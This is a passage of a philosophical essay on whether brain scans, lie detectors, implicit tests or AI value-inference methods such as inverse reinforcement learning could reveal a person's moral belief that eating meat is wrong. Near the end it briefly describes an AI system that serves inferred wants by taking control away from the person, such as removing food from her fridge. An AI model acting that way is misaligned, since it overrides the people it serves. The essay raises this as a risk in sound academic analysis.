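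The representation would also have to play the right role in her thinking, or the scan would find too many beliefs. In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, Schwitzgebel (2022) reports Eric Mandelbaum's view that someone who hears "dogs are made of paper" comes to believe it, even after rejecting it as obviously false, because the mind stores the sentence and it starts to influence their thinking. If so, a scan might find the belief that eating meat is wrong in any butcher who has heard someone say so.

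Dispositionalists would regard anything stored in the brain, such as the sentence about newborn giraffes in Andi's head, as at most evidence of belief. They could still use the scan to predict how the ethicist would respond in any situation. This is the most promising way to learn her whole pattern of responses without putting her in every situation, though nobody could check all the predictions. If the pattern were mixed, the scan would show exactly how she is divided, but not whether she believes that eating meat is wrong.

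Functionalists would probably learn the most from a scan of her brain at work, because it could help trace which states cause which. They would still have to decide how much of the belief's usual role a state must play to count as that belief. They would also need information from outside her brain, such as what similar states typically do in other people and which animals her thoughts are about.

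Smithies holds that belief is a disposition to feel convinced. If so, scientists testing for a belief would have to know which brain states feel like conviction, and they could learn that only with the help of people's reports.

For interpretationists, the scan would add more facts to interpret, and two interpretations might still fit all of them equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of Rudolfo helps explain why interpretationists and dispositionalists care so little about what is inside the head. Rudolfo is an alien who steps off a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist. It seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points, whatever is going on inside him. If he also campaigned against factory farms and refused meat, discovering that he had no brain would hardly show that he saw nothing wrong with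 eating meat.

### A fake lie detector and a real one

Existing instruments fall far short of such a scan, and most aim at something narrower than belief. In the bogus pipeline, which Edward Jones and Harold Sigall proposed in 1971, researchers present a machine to participants as an infallible lie detector. The machine measures nothing, but people who trust it have a reason to answer honestly, as Aguinis and Henle explain in *Empirical Assessment of the Ethics of the Bogus Pipeline*. *Unraveling honest responding* (Zaal, Ongena and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which every participant wore sensors on the cheek and wrist. The experimenter told some participants that the sensors recorded muscle activity and told others that the sensors could detect deception.

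*Twenty years of bogus pipeline research* (Roese and Jamieson, 1993) combined 31 studies of the procedure. Aguinis and Henle give the average effect as 0.40 standard deviations. With an effect that size, someone who trusted the machine would give a less flattering answer than someone without it about 61% of the time. In a separate analysis of how many people admitted to smoking, the effect was only 0.13. There is little recent evidence. Zaal and colleagues reviewed 121 experiments on reducing flattering answers, published from 2017 to 2021. Only three used the bogus pipeline, and the reviewers count one of these as a success and two as mixed.

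The procedure makes people more sincere, but it doesn't measure their beliefs. A man who tells his vegetarian date that he thinks eating meat is wrong might take it back if he thought a machine would expose him. If he has deceived himself about what he believes, he isn't knowingly lying, so his answer should stay the same. A less flattering answer isn't always more accurate, since a nervous person may confess to too much.

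A polygraph records things like heart rate during questioning, and an examiner infers from the changes whether the person is lying. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) used 57 studies to estimate its accuracy. The median accuracy index in 52 sets of laboratory data was 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If we picked one liar and one truthful person at random, the liar's results would look more deceptive about 86% of the time. The Council concluded that, for questions about a specific incident, the polygraph works "well above chance, though well below perfection" on people who haven't learned how to beat it, and that its accuracy is almost certainly lower outside the laboratory.

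Even a fairly accurate test can work badly when few people are lying. The National Research Council gives the example of 10 spies among 10,000 employees and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than the research supports. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail, so only about one in 200 of those who fail is a spy. If they set it so that only 39 loyal employees fail, eight of the 10 spies pass.

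Liars may be more common among inmates who want better food. Suppose 500 inmates tell the governor that they think eating meat is wrong, and 50 of them are lying. With the more sensitive setting, 40 liars would fail the test, but so would about 72 honest inmates.

These invented figures are probably generous to the polygraph. In a laboratory, researchers know who is lying about a mock theft because they told some participants to commit it. The National Research Council criticises studies of real investigations for often lacking a clear, independent way to determine the truth. Moral beliefs are harder still to verify, because a researcher can't instruct someone to believe that eating meat is wrong. People may also react strongly because the test makes them anxious or because they belong to a stigmatised group. At best, the polygraph detects insincerity, so an inmate who is honestly mistaken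 about his own beliefs should pass.

### Measuring associations

Psychologists designed implicit measures to assess thoughts and feelings without asking about them. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words or pictures into categories as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. Someone who is faster when "meat" shares a key with "bad" than when it shares one with "good" presumably associates meat with bad things.

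*Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* reports a review by Greenwald and Lai, which found that the test is fairly consistent within a single session, averaging 0.80 across 257 studies on a scale where 1 is perfect. But when people took the test again on another occasion, the correlation between their two scores averaged only 0.50 across 58 studies. On the usual interpretation, about half of the variation in people's scores reflects something stable about them.

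In *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes*, Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2023) looked for the source of this instability. They analysed six datasets in which a total of 2,036 people took a test about race twice. They used statistical models to separate people's associations from the processes that help them respond accurately. The estimates of the accuracy processes were fairly stable over time, but the estimates of the associations weren't. Either the associations depended on the situation, or they were stable and the test measured them badly.

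If these scores revealed beliefs that guide conduct, changing the scores should change what people do. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. The procedures could change scores, though often by less than 0.30 standard deviations, but they generally produced trivial changes in behaviour. The changes in scores didn't explain the changes in behaviour. Most of the studies used brief procedures in a single session, so longer programmes might do better.

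These tests measure association rather than belief. An anthropologist who has spent years among people who forbid pork may quickly link pork with "bad" without thinking it wrong to eat. Corneille and Gawronski think researchers usually do better to ask people, as they write in *Self-reports are better measurement instruments than implicit measures* (2024). They accept in their *Reply to 'Temporal stability in measurements matters only for stable constructs'* (2025) that a measure of passing states needn't give the same result twice. But stability matters if researchers want to predict later behaviour, as they often do. It should also matter for moral beliefs, since people normally keep them from one day to the next.

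### Reading brain activity

In 2003, the National Research Council found that no alternative to the polygraph, including measures of brain activity, had yet outperformed it. Researchers have since tried to detect lies with functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood flow in the brain. In 2011, Giorgio Ganis and colleagues reported identifying every participant who was concealing their date of birth. But accuracy fell to 33% when participants disguised their responses with tiny, hidden movements of their fingers and toes. Like the polygraph, this method aims to detect insincerity.

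In 2008, Sam Harris, Sameer Sheth and Mark Cohen reported looking for belief in the brain by scanning 14 adults as they judged whether statements, some about ethics, were true, false or undecidable. Participants had more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex when they judged a statement true than when they judged one false. But the researchers sorted the judgments by which button people pressed, so they were studying what people sincerely say. Roskies's patients have damage in the same part of the brain and still answer moral questions much as others do, so believing can hardly consist in activity there.

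In 2023, Jerry Tang and colleagues built something a little like a decoder for V-waves. They trained it on many hours of brain scans of people listening to stories. It could then roughly paraphrase a new story that a participant heard or silently told herself. Participants could defeat it by thinking about something else, such as a list of animals. Even a perfect decoder of this kind would reveal only the words going through someone's mind. If she silently thought "poor thing" over a lamb chop, the researchers would find the thought as hard to interpret as she does.

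### Fallible and useless tests

A fallible test can still be worth using, but a useless one, such as a coin toss, leaves us as uncertain as before. In the prison example, each inmate has a 10% chance of being a liar before the polygraph test. That chance rises to about 36% for an inmate who fails and falls below 3% for one who passes. These results don't justify refusing anyone a meal, but they could help the governor decide whom to question further. The National Research Council similarly advised that if agencies screen employees with the polygraph at all, they should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate.

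Whether a test is useful depends on the question. Suppose an inmate sincerely says that eating meat is wrong but swaps his lentils for bacon every Friday. A polygraph wouldn't help the prison governor decide what he believes, because she already knows he is sincere. She would learn more by asking the kitchen for a better lentil stew and seeing whether he still swapped it for bacon.

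## What can an AI system infer about a person's values?

Some AI systems infer what people care about from their choices, as a prison governor might by offering an inmate a better stew and watching whether he still swaps it for bacon, but with far more data. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program searches for a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, that would explain a record of people's choices. Programmers can then use the reward function to guide a system that acts for those people. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh factors such as traffic, distance and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

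Few travellers think it is wrong to take the route they take, but some people think it is wrong to eat what they eat. Suppose a system orders a woman's groceries, and its only evidence is that she eats meat at nine dinners in ten. She might love meat and eat lentils for variety. Or she might think eating meat is wrong and manage to live by that view one night in ten. Her dinners fit both explanations, so the system's designers have to decide whether to treat her meat-eating as evidence of her values or as a failure to live by them. Rawat and Rust note that inverse reinforcement learning, like related methods in economics, assumes that people choose rationally given what they believe. That assumption rules out weakness of will, so a system built on it would infer that the woman values eating meat.

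### Nine dinners in ten

Designers usually allow for some mistakes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common way of doing so, a softmax model of choice. In this model, the more someone values an option, the more likely she is to choose it, but she sometimes chooses another. For two options:

> P(meat) = e^(β·U(meat)) / [e^(β·U(meat)) + e^(β·U(lentils))]

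- P(meat) is the probability that she chooses meat.
- U(meat) and U(lentils) are how much she values each dinner.
- β is her rationality, meaning how reliably she chooses what she values. If β is 0 she chooses at random, and if it is very large she almost always chooses what she values more.
- e is a constant, about 2.718.

Dividing the probability of meat by the probability of lentils leaves e^(β·[U(meat) − U(lentils)]). She eats meat nine times as often as lentils, so:

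> β × [U(meat) − U(lentils)] = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

Her dinners therefore fix the product of her rationality and the difference in value, but neither of these on its own.

| Rationality (β) | U(meat) − U(lentils) | What she is like |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 1 | Likes meat somewhat more and chooses fairly reliably |
| 0.22 | 10 | Likes meat much more but chooses carelessly |
| −2.2 | −1 | Likes meat less and tends to choose what she likes less |

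*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about longer series of decisions. If a program assumes the wrong amount of randomness, the reward function it infers is a rescaled version of the real one. Rescaling by a positive number is mostly harmless, because doubling every value doesn't change which dinner she prefers, but a negative β does change it. Softmax models normally assume that β is never below zero, which rules this out, but nothing about her dinners supports that assumption.

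A person who generally chose what she valued less would be very strange. But someone who is weak-willed about meat might choose the meal she values less at most dinners and choose sensibly everywhere else. Watching her choose films would show that her β for films is positive, meaning that she tends to choose the films she values more. We could infer the same about her dinners only if she chooses them as sensibly as she chooses films.

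### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right answer

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a much more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They imagine a system that already knows what a person would do in every situation, so watching her for longer can't help. They model her behaviour π as a planner p applied to a reward function R, so that p(R) = π. The reward function contains what she wants, and the planner contains everything about how she turns wants into actions, including her biases and lapses.

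For any reward function, some planner produces exactly a given person's behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce that behaviour regardless. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any view about what the person wants. An AI system also has no safe option, because whatever it does, there is some set of wants by which it does at least half as badly as any system could.

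This is not yet very surprising, since scientists can also draw endlessly many curves through the same data points. They usually deal with this by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to argue that this remedy fails here, even when we measure complexity precisely, as the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. These pairs all fit the woman's behaviour:

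| Planner | Reward function | What she wants |
|---|---|---|
| Does what she does, whatever she wants | 0 for everything | Nothing |
| Takes whatever gives the most reward at once | 1 for each thing she does, 0 for anything else | Exactly what she does, including every lapse |
| Takes whatever gives the least reward at once | −1 for each thing she does, 0 for anything else | To avoid everything she does |
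| A realistic mixture of good sense and bias | Realistic wants | Roughly what a friend would say she wants |
| The reverse of the realistic planner | The reverse of the realistic wants | The opposite of what a friend would say |

The argument against simplicity is:

1. Any pair that fits her behaviour contains enough information to reproduce it, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
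2. The first three pairs in the table add only a few short instructions to a description of her behaviour, so they are about as simple as a pair can be.
3. The realistic pair also has to specify how strong each of her biases is, so it is probably more complex.
4. Reversing both parts of the realistic pair adds little more than two minus signs, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the realistic one.
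5. So a system that prefers simpler pairs will tend to choose one of the first three, and can't tell the realistic pair from its reverse.

The third step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with examples such as an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a realistic planner would have to reproduce such details. They also point out that people disagree about which choices are rational, so a description of someone's biases partly reflects the views of the person describing them. The whole argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the realistic pair has a one-character name. But even if the third step is false, the fourth still doesn't settle whether the woman loves meat or hates it.

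People nevertheless judge what other people want every day, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, because nobody can deduce them from observation alone. The principle of charity, by which an interpreter treats people as mostly consistent and right, is a similar assumption.

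"Normative" may be too strong a word for some of them. It seems to be an ordinary fact about human beings that they usually eat what they like, and biology could help explain it. But a system would need to know what people like before it could check this against their behaviour.

### Adding words and feelings

The woman can also tell the system that eating meat is wrong, but this alone doesn't avoid the problem. Speech is also behavior, and a strange enough planner could produce the same words whatever she wanted. Her words and feelings are evidence of what she wants only if the system assumes something about when people say or feel such things.

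We can see how much depends on these assumptions by giving them numbers. Suppose a system starts with even odds that the woman thinks eating meat is wrong. It then learns that she says it is, that she eats it at most dinners and that she feels reluctant when she does. For each sign, a likelihood ratio compares how common the sign is among people who think eating meat is wrong with how common it is among people who don't. A ratio above 1 favours the belief, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. These figures are invented:

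- 90% of those who think eating meat is wrong say so, and so do 30% of the others. The ratio is 3.
- 40% of those who think it is wrong eat it at most dinners, compared with 90% of the others. The ratio is about 0.44.
- 70% of those who think it is wrong feel reluctant, compared with 20% of the others. The ratio is 3.5.

Multiplying the starting odds by all three ratios gives odds of about 4.7 to 1, or a probability of 82%. But suppose she lives among vegetarians, where 80% of people who see nothing wrong with eating meat condemn it anyway to fit in. The ratio for her words then falls to 1.125. If she also grew up in a family that banned meat, perhaps 60% of people with her background who see nothing wrong with eating it would still feel reluctant, and the ratio for her reluctance falls to about 1.17.

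| What the system assumes | Words | Eating | Reluctance | Probability that she thinks it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her words and reluctance mostly reflect her moral view | 3 | 0.44 | 3.5 | 82% |
| Her words are mostly signalling | 1.125 | 0.44 | 3.5 | 64% |
| Her words are mostly signalling and her reluctance comes mostly from her upbringing | 1.125 | 0.44 | 1.17 | 37% |

The woman says, does and feels the same things in every row. The rows differ only in the assumptions linking these signs to belief, and that is enough to change the answer from probably yes to probably no.

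Real data could replace some of the invented figures, but not easily. Among the ethicists Schwitzgebel and Rust surveyed, 27% of those who rated eating meat as bad had eaten it the evening before, compared with 52% of the others. That gives a ratio of about 0.52, not far from 0.44. But the ratings are also statements, so we can use this ratio for belief only if we already trust what people say.

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the signs are independent, meaning that once we know whether someone thinks eating meat is wrong, one sign doesn't help us predict the others. This is doubtful, because a vegetarian upbringing can make a person both condemn meat and feel reluctant to eat it, even if she no longer sees anything wrong with it. In the first row of the table, independence implies that only 6% of people who don't think eating meat is wrong show both signs (30% of 20%). If everyone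 in this group who feels reluctant also condemns meat, 20% show both. Suppose the signs are still independent among people who do think it is wrong, so that 63% of them show both. The combined ratio is then 3.15 instead of 10.5, and the probability falls from 82% to 58%, although the separate ratios haven't changed.

Dependence between signs can also make one of them stronger evidence. People who happily eat meat every night have little reason to condemn it unless their friends do, so their condemnation may be better evidence of the belief than the same words from someone who rarely eats meat. A system could learn from many people's records how often these signs occur together, but not, from those records alone, how often they occur together among people who have the belief.

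### Looking for wants inside the head

One response to Armstrong and Mindermann's result is to use other evidence besides behaviour. They illustrate the problem with a poker game in which Alice has strong cards and can call or fold, either of which ends the hand. She calls, perhaps because she wants to win money and thinks from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confident manner that he has the better hand. These opposite motives lead to the same choice.

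If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%, or estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is *below* 50%. But this helps only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning, and human brains don't have labelled variables.

Armstrong has since proposed starting from what he calls partial preferences. People often mentally compare two situations that differ in one respect, as when someone wishes she were rich rather than poor. Armstrong would weight each of these comparisons by its intensity and combine them to work out the person's preferences. People also have preferences about their preferences, such as wanting to be more generous, and these would raise or lower the weights of the others. Because questions can create preferences as well as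 reveal them, he would rely on the comparisons people make when asked simple questions that don't put them in an unusual state of mind.

The woman might have several partial preferences about the same dinner. She might think lamb would taste better than lentils, that it would be better if no lamb had died, and that she would like to be someone who didn't want lamb. This describes her better than a single number for how much she values meat. But deciding how much each thought should count requires a further normative assumption, and Armstrong accepts that defining preferences in this way is a choice. The thought that it would be better if no lamb had died may also not be a moral belief.

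### Reading beliefs and values from a brain

June Ku's *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* describes a more complete procedure, written as computer code. It assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of a person's brain. A system would first look for a decision algorithm, which describes the brain in terms of preferences and degrees of belief. The algorithm must have the same structure as the causal processes in the brain, summarise the person's behaviour compactly and interpret the person as charitably as possible. The system would then work out what the person's beliefs and preferences are about, starting with sensations and building up to the things in the world that cause those sensations.

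Ku's functionalist requirement about structure would rule out many of the odd pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. For example, a planner that ignores all wants has no process that corresponds to the woman's weighing of taste against guilt. But structure alone may not rule out the reversed pair. Someone could relabel the brain state that represents wanting meat as hating it, and the next step as choosing what she hates, without changing any cause or effect. The procedure would then need charity to exclude this interpretation, so it still depends on a normative assumption.

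A reader of Ku's proposal raised a related worry using a thermostat. A metal spring opens or closes a switch, but we can't tell whether the device is working towards a warmer or cooler room until we know whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. In the same way, what someone wants may depend on what her brain is connected to. Ku replies that a person can refer to things outside her brain through how she reasons about the causes of her sensations, so her brain contains more of the answer than the thermostat does.

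Ku's proposal goes beyond a person's current values. The procedure would simulate many ways the person's thinking might continue and combine the resulting values, giving more weight to continuations that better satisfy the person's own standards for deciding what to value. It would discount changes that have other causes, such as noise or bias, which Ku calls distortions. In answers to questions online, Ku says that a standard isn't a distortion merely because the person ends up rejecting it, and that she expects people's standards to overlap a great deal without being identical.

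This would be useful for the woman at dinner, because it distinguishes a change of mind she would endorse from one that comes from hunger. But it doesn't show what she believes today. If years of ideal reflection would lead her to think that eating meat is wrong, the procedure would attribute that value to her idealised self, though she could still be a contented meat eater now. The procedure also has practical limits. Ku expects most of the code to be computable in principle, but says the complexity may be "super-duper exponentially exponential".

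### Preferences are not yet moral beliefs

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a different assumption, called resource rationality. People have limited time, attention and memory, and many of their mistakes are what we would expect if they used these sensibly. Habits, for example, save them the effort of planning every meal. This assumption would give a system a reason to reject the idea that the woman regularly picks what she values less. The system would also give more weight to choices she made after thinking carefully, so if she orders lentils when she plans the week's meals and grabs a burger when she is tired, it would treat the lentils as better evidence of what she values.

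The assumption is attractive because it allows for mistakes without treating people as if they chose at random, but people can be weak-willed even when they've had time to think. Someone can deliberate for half an hour, conclude that she shouldn't have the burger, and order it anyway. A system that took the order she placed after deliberating as the best evidence of her values would be wrong about her.

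Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object to treating preferences as the basic facts about what people value. A preference is only a ranking of one option above another. That ranking can mean that a person is disposed to choose the first option, likes it more, or judges it better all things considered. The woman may be disposed to choose meat and like it more, yet judge that she ought to have lentils, so which dinner she prefers depends on which of these we mean.

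None of the three is the same as thinking that eating meat is wrong. The man with anaemia judges that beef is the better choice even though he thinks eating it is somewhat wrong, and someone else may judge that lentils are better because they are cheap. To tell these people apart, a system would have to represent their reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by separate standards, such as health or kindness, then weighs these evaluations against each other as far as she can, and then decides. This model can describe someone who finds meat both cruel and delicious and can't say how much cruelty a good dinner is worth, whereas a utility function would have to put cruelty and taste on one scale.

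This model makes it easier to say where a lapse occurs. Eating the burger may be wrong by the woman's standard of kindness even though she decides to eat it. An AI system would still need evidence that she applies that standard, and the obvious sources remain her words, deeds and feelings.

### Newer ways to infer values

Recent methods represent people's values in more detail, but they also build in assumptions about lapses. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt et al., 2026) presents a method that learns both what a value means in a given setting and how much weight each person gives it. The paper tests the method in simulations of firefighting and of route choice in a road network inspired by Shanghai's. The method is for agents whose behaviour is guided mainly by their values. A programmer can build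 such agents for a simulation, but if the method were applied to the woman's dinners, it would presumably estimate that she gives animals little weight.

*Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) examines how people infer motives from choices about money. One player chose between two ways of paying herself and a stranger, and in some rounds another participant predicted her choice. A single choice rarely reveals a single motive, since someone may give money away out of generosity or out of guilt at being better off. Stanley and colleagues therefore varied the payments widely and compared 526 formulas for what people might care about. They warn that if a formula has no separate term for altruism, concern for others will show up as a dislike of inequality. Likewise, if a model of someone's dinner choices includes only taste, price and health, a moral objection to meat may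 show up as a dislike of its taste.

Participants updated their predictions much as a statistical model with graded motives would, which supports the idea that people can learn about each other's motives from their choices. But their initial expectations were partly wrong. They expected others to mind being worse off than a stranger more than being better off, whereas the players who made the choices tended to mind being better off more.

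A system could instead learn how behaviour relates to wants from cases where the wants are already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes this for reward functions, and mentions earlier work that estimated people's driving skill by assuming they don't want to hit obstacles. Researchers can't label people's moral beliefs in a comparable way, because they can't assign those beliefs to participants.

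Most of these methods also assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work makes this assumption even when it tries to model people's errors, and considers people who are still learning. For example, someone might eat meat every night in January, at 90% of dinners in February and at 70% in March. Her average makes her look like an enthusiastic meat eater, but the trend suggests that she is giving it up.

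Economists have long combined data on what people say they would choose with data on what they actually choose. According to *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025), some earlier methods had to restrict how far the two could differ, and most needed both kinds of data from the same people. With moral beliefs, the difference is often what we want to explain, so a method that assumes it is small would do little to help us understand the woman who condemns eating meat but still eats it.

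*Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) addresses conflicts between people's choices and their stated reasons. It uses a Dutch survey in which 1,376 people divided 100 points among six energy policies, and 876 of them explained at least one choice. One method scores each value by adding up the points a person gave to the policies associated with it. In the paper's example, cost-effectiveness scores 100 and cooperation scores 80. Another method corrects such scores using people's reasons. Suppose this person gave 30 points to leaving energy to the market and mentioned only cooperation as her reason. The method would stop counting those points towards cost-effectiveness, whose score would drop to 70, below cooperation's 80.

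Correcting for such conflicts brought the estimates closer to the judgments of human evaluators. This is some of the most relevant evidence available, but it has two limits. Dividing points in a survey requires no sacrifice, so it is more like stating a view than giving up meat. The method also gives reasons priority over choices by design, following the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that people who value something treat it as a reason when they deliberate. The human evaluators may have made the same assumption. A better test would ask people for their moral views and reasons, record what they eat for several months, and see whether the combined estimate predicts what they do when a meat-free meal becomes as cheap and tasty as one with meat. Even this wouldn't show that the best predictor was a moral belief.

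Systems can also infer values from other values. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) says he is highly confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because the cousin presumably wants to stay healthy. Similarly, if a system knew that the woman thinks it is wrong to make animals suffer for pleasure and believes that farms do so, it could infer that she would object to factory-farmed meat. But if she hasn't drawn that conclusion herself, the system would have identified a commitment that follows from her views rather than a belief she holds.

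### Which of her attitudes should a system serve?

Even if a system knew for certain that the woman thinks eating meat is wrong, it would not follow that it should stop ordering meat. She may want help living by her view, or she may think her dinner is none of the system's business. De Font-Reaulx raises a similar question about someone who wants to smoke only because he falsely believes it will hardly affect his health. A system could serve the desire he has or the one he would have if he knew the facts, and learning more about his present state of mind would not settle which it should serve.

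Treating a person's lapses as errors to correct is also risky. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if a system aims only to maximise what it infers a person wants, and she pursues this imperfectly, it can do better by taking control away from her. A system that removes the ham from her fridge every Friday might wrong her even if it has correctly identified her moral belief.

Serving a person's moral beliefs can be bad for other people too. If Huckleberry Finn had asked such a system for help and it had served his belief that he ought to turn Jim in, it would have helped return Jim to slavery. Most designers would rather it served Huck's reluctance to turn him in. But that would be their own moral judgment, and they shouldn't present it as a discovery about what Huck really believed, especially since people tend to see whichever side of someone they agree with as his "true self".

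Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow standards that suit their role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on, rather than simply satisfy preferences. A good human assistant who notices that his employer condemns eating meat but keeps ordering it can ask whether she would like meat-free dinners for the week, and what he should do if she changes her mind partway through. He doesn't have to decide what she believes. Her answer gives him good reason to order one kind of meal or the other, but it doesn't show that she thinks eating meat is wrong, because someone who is content to eat meat but wants to save money might give the same answer.
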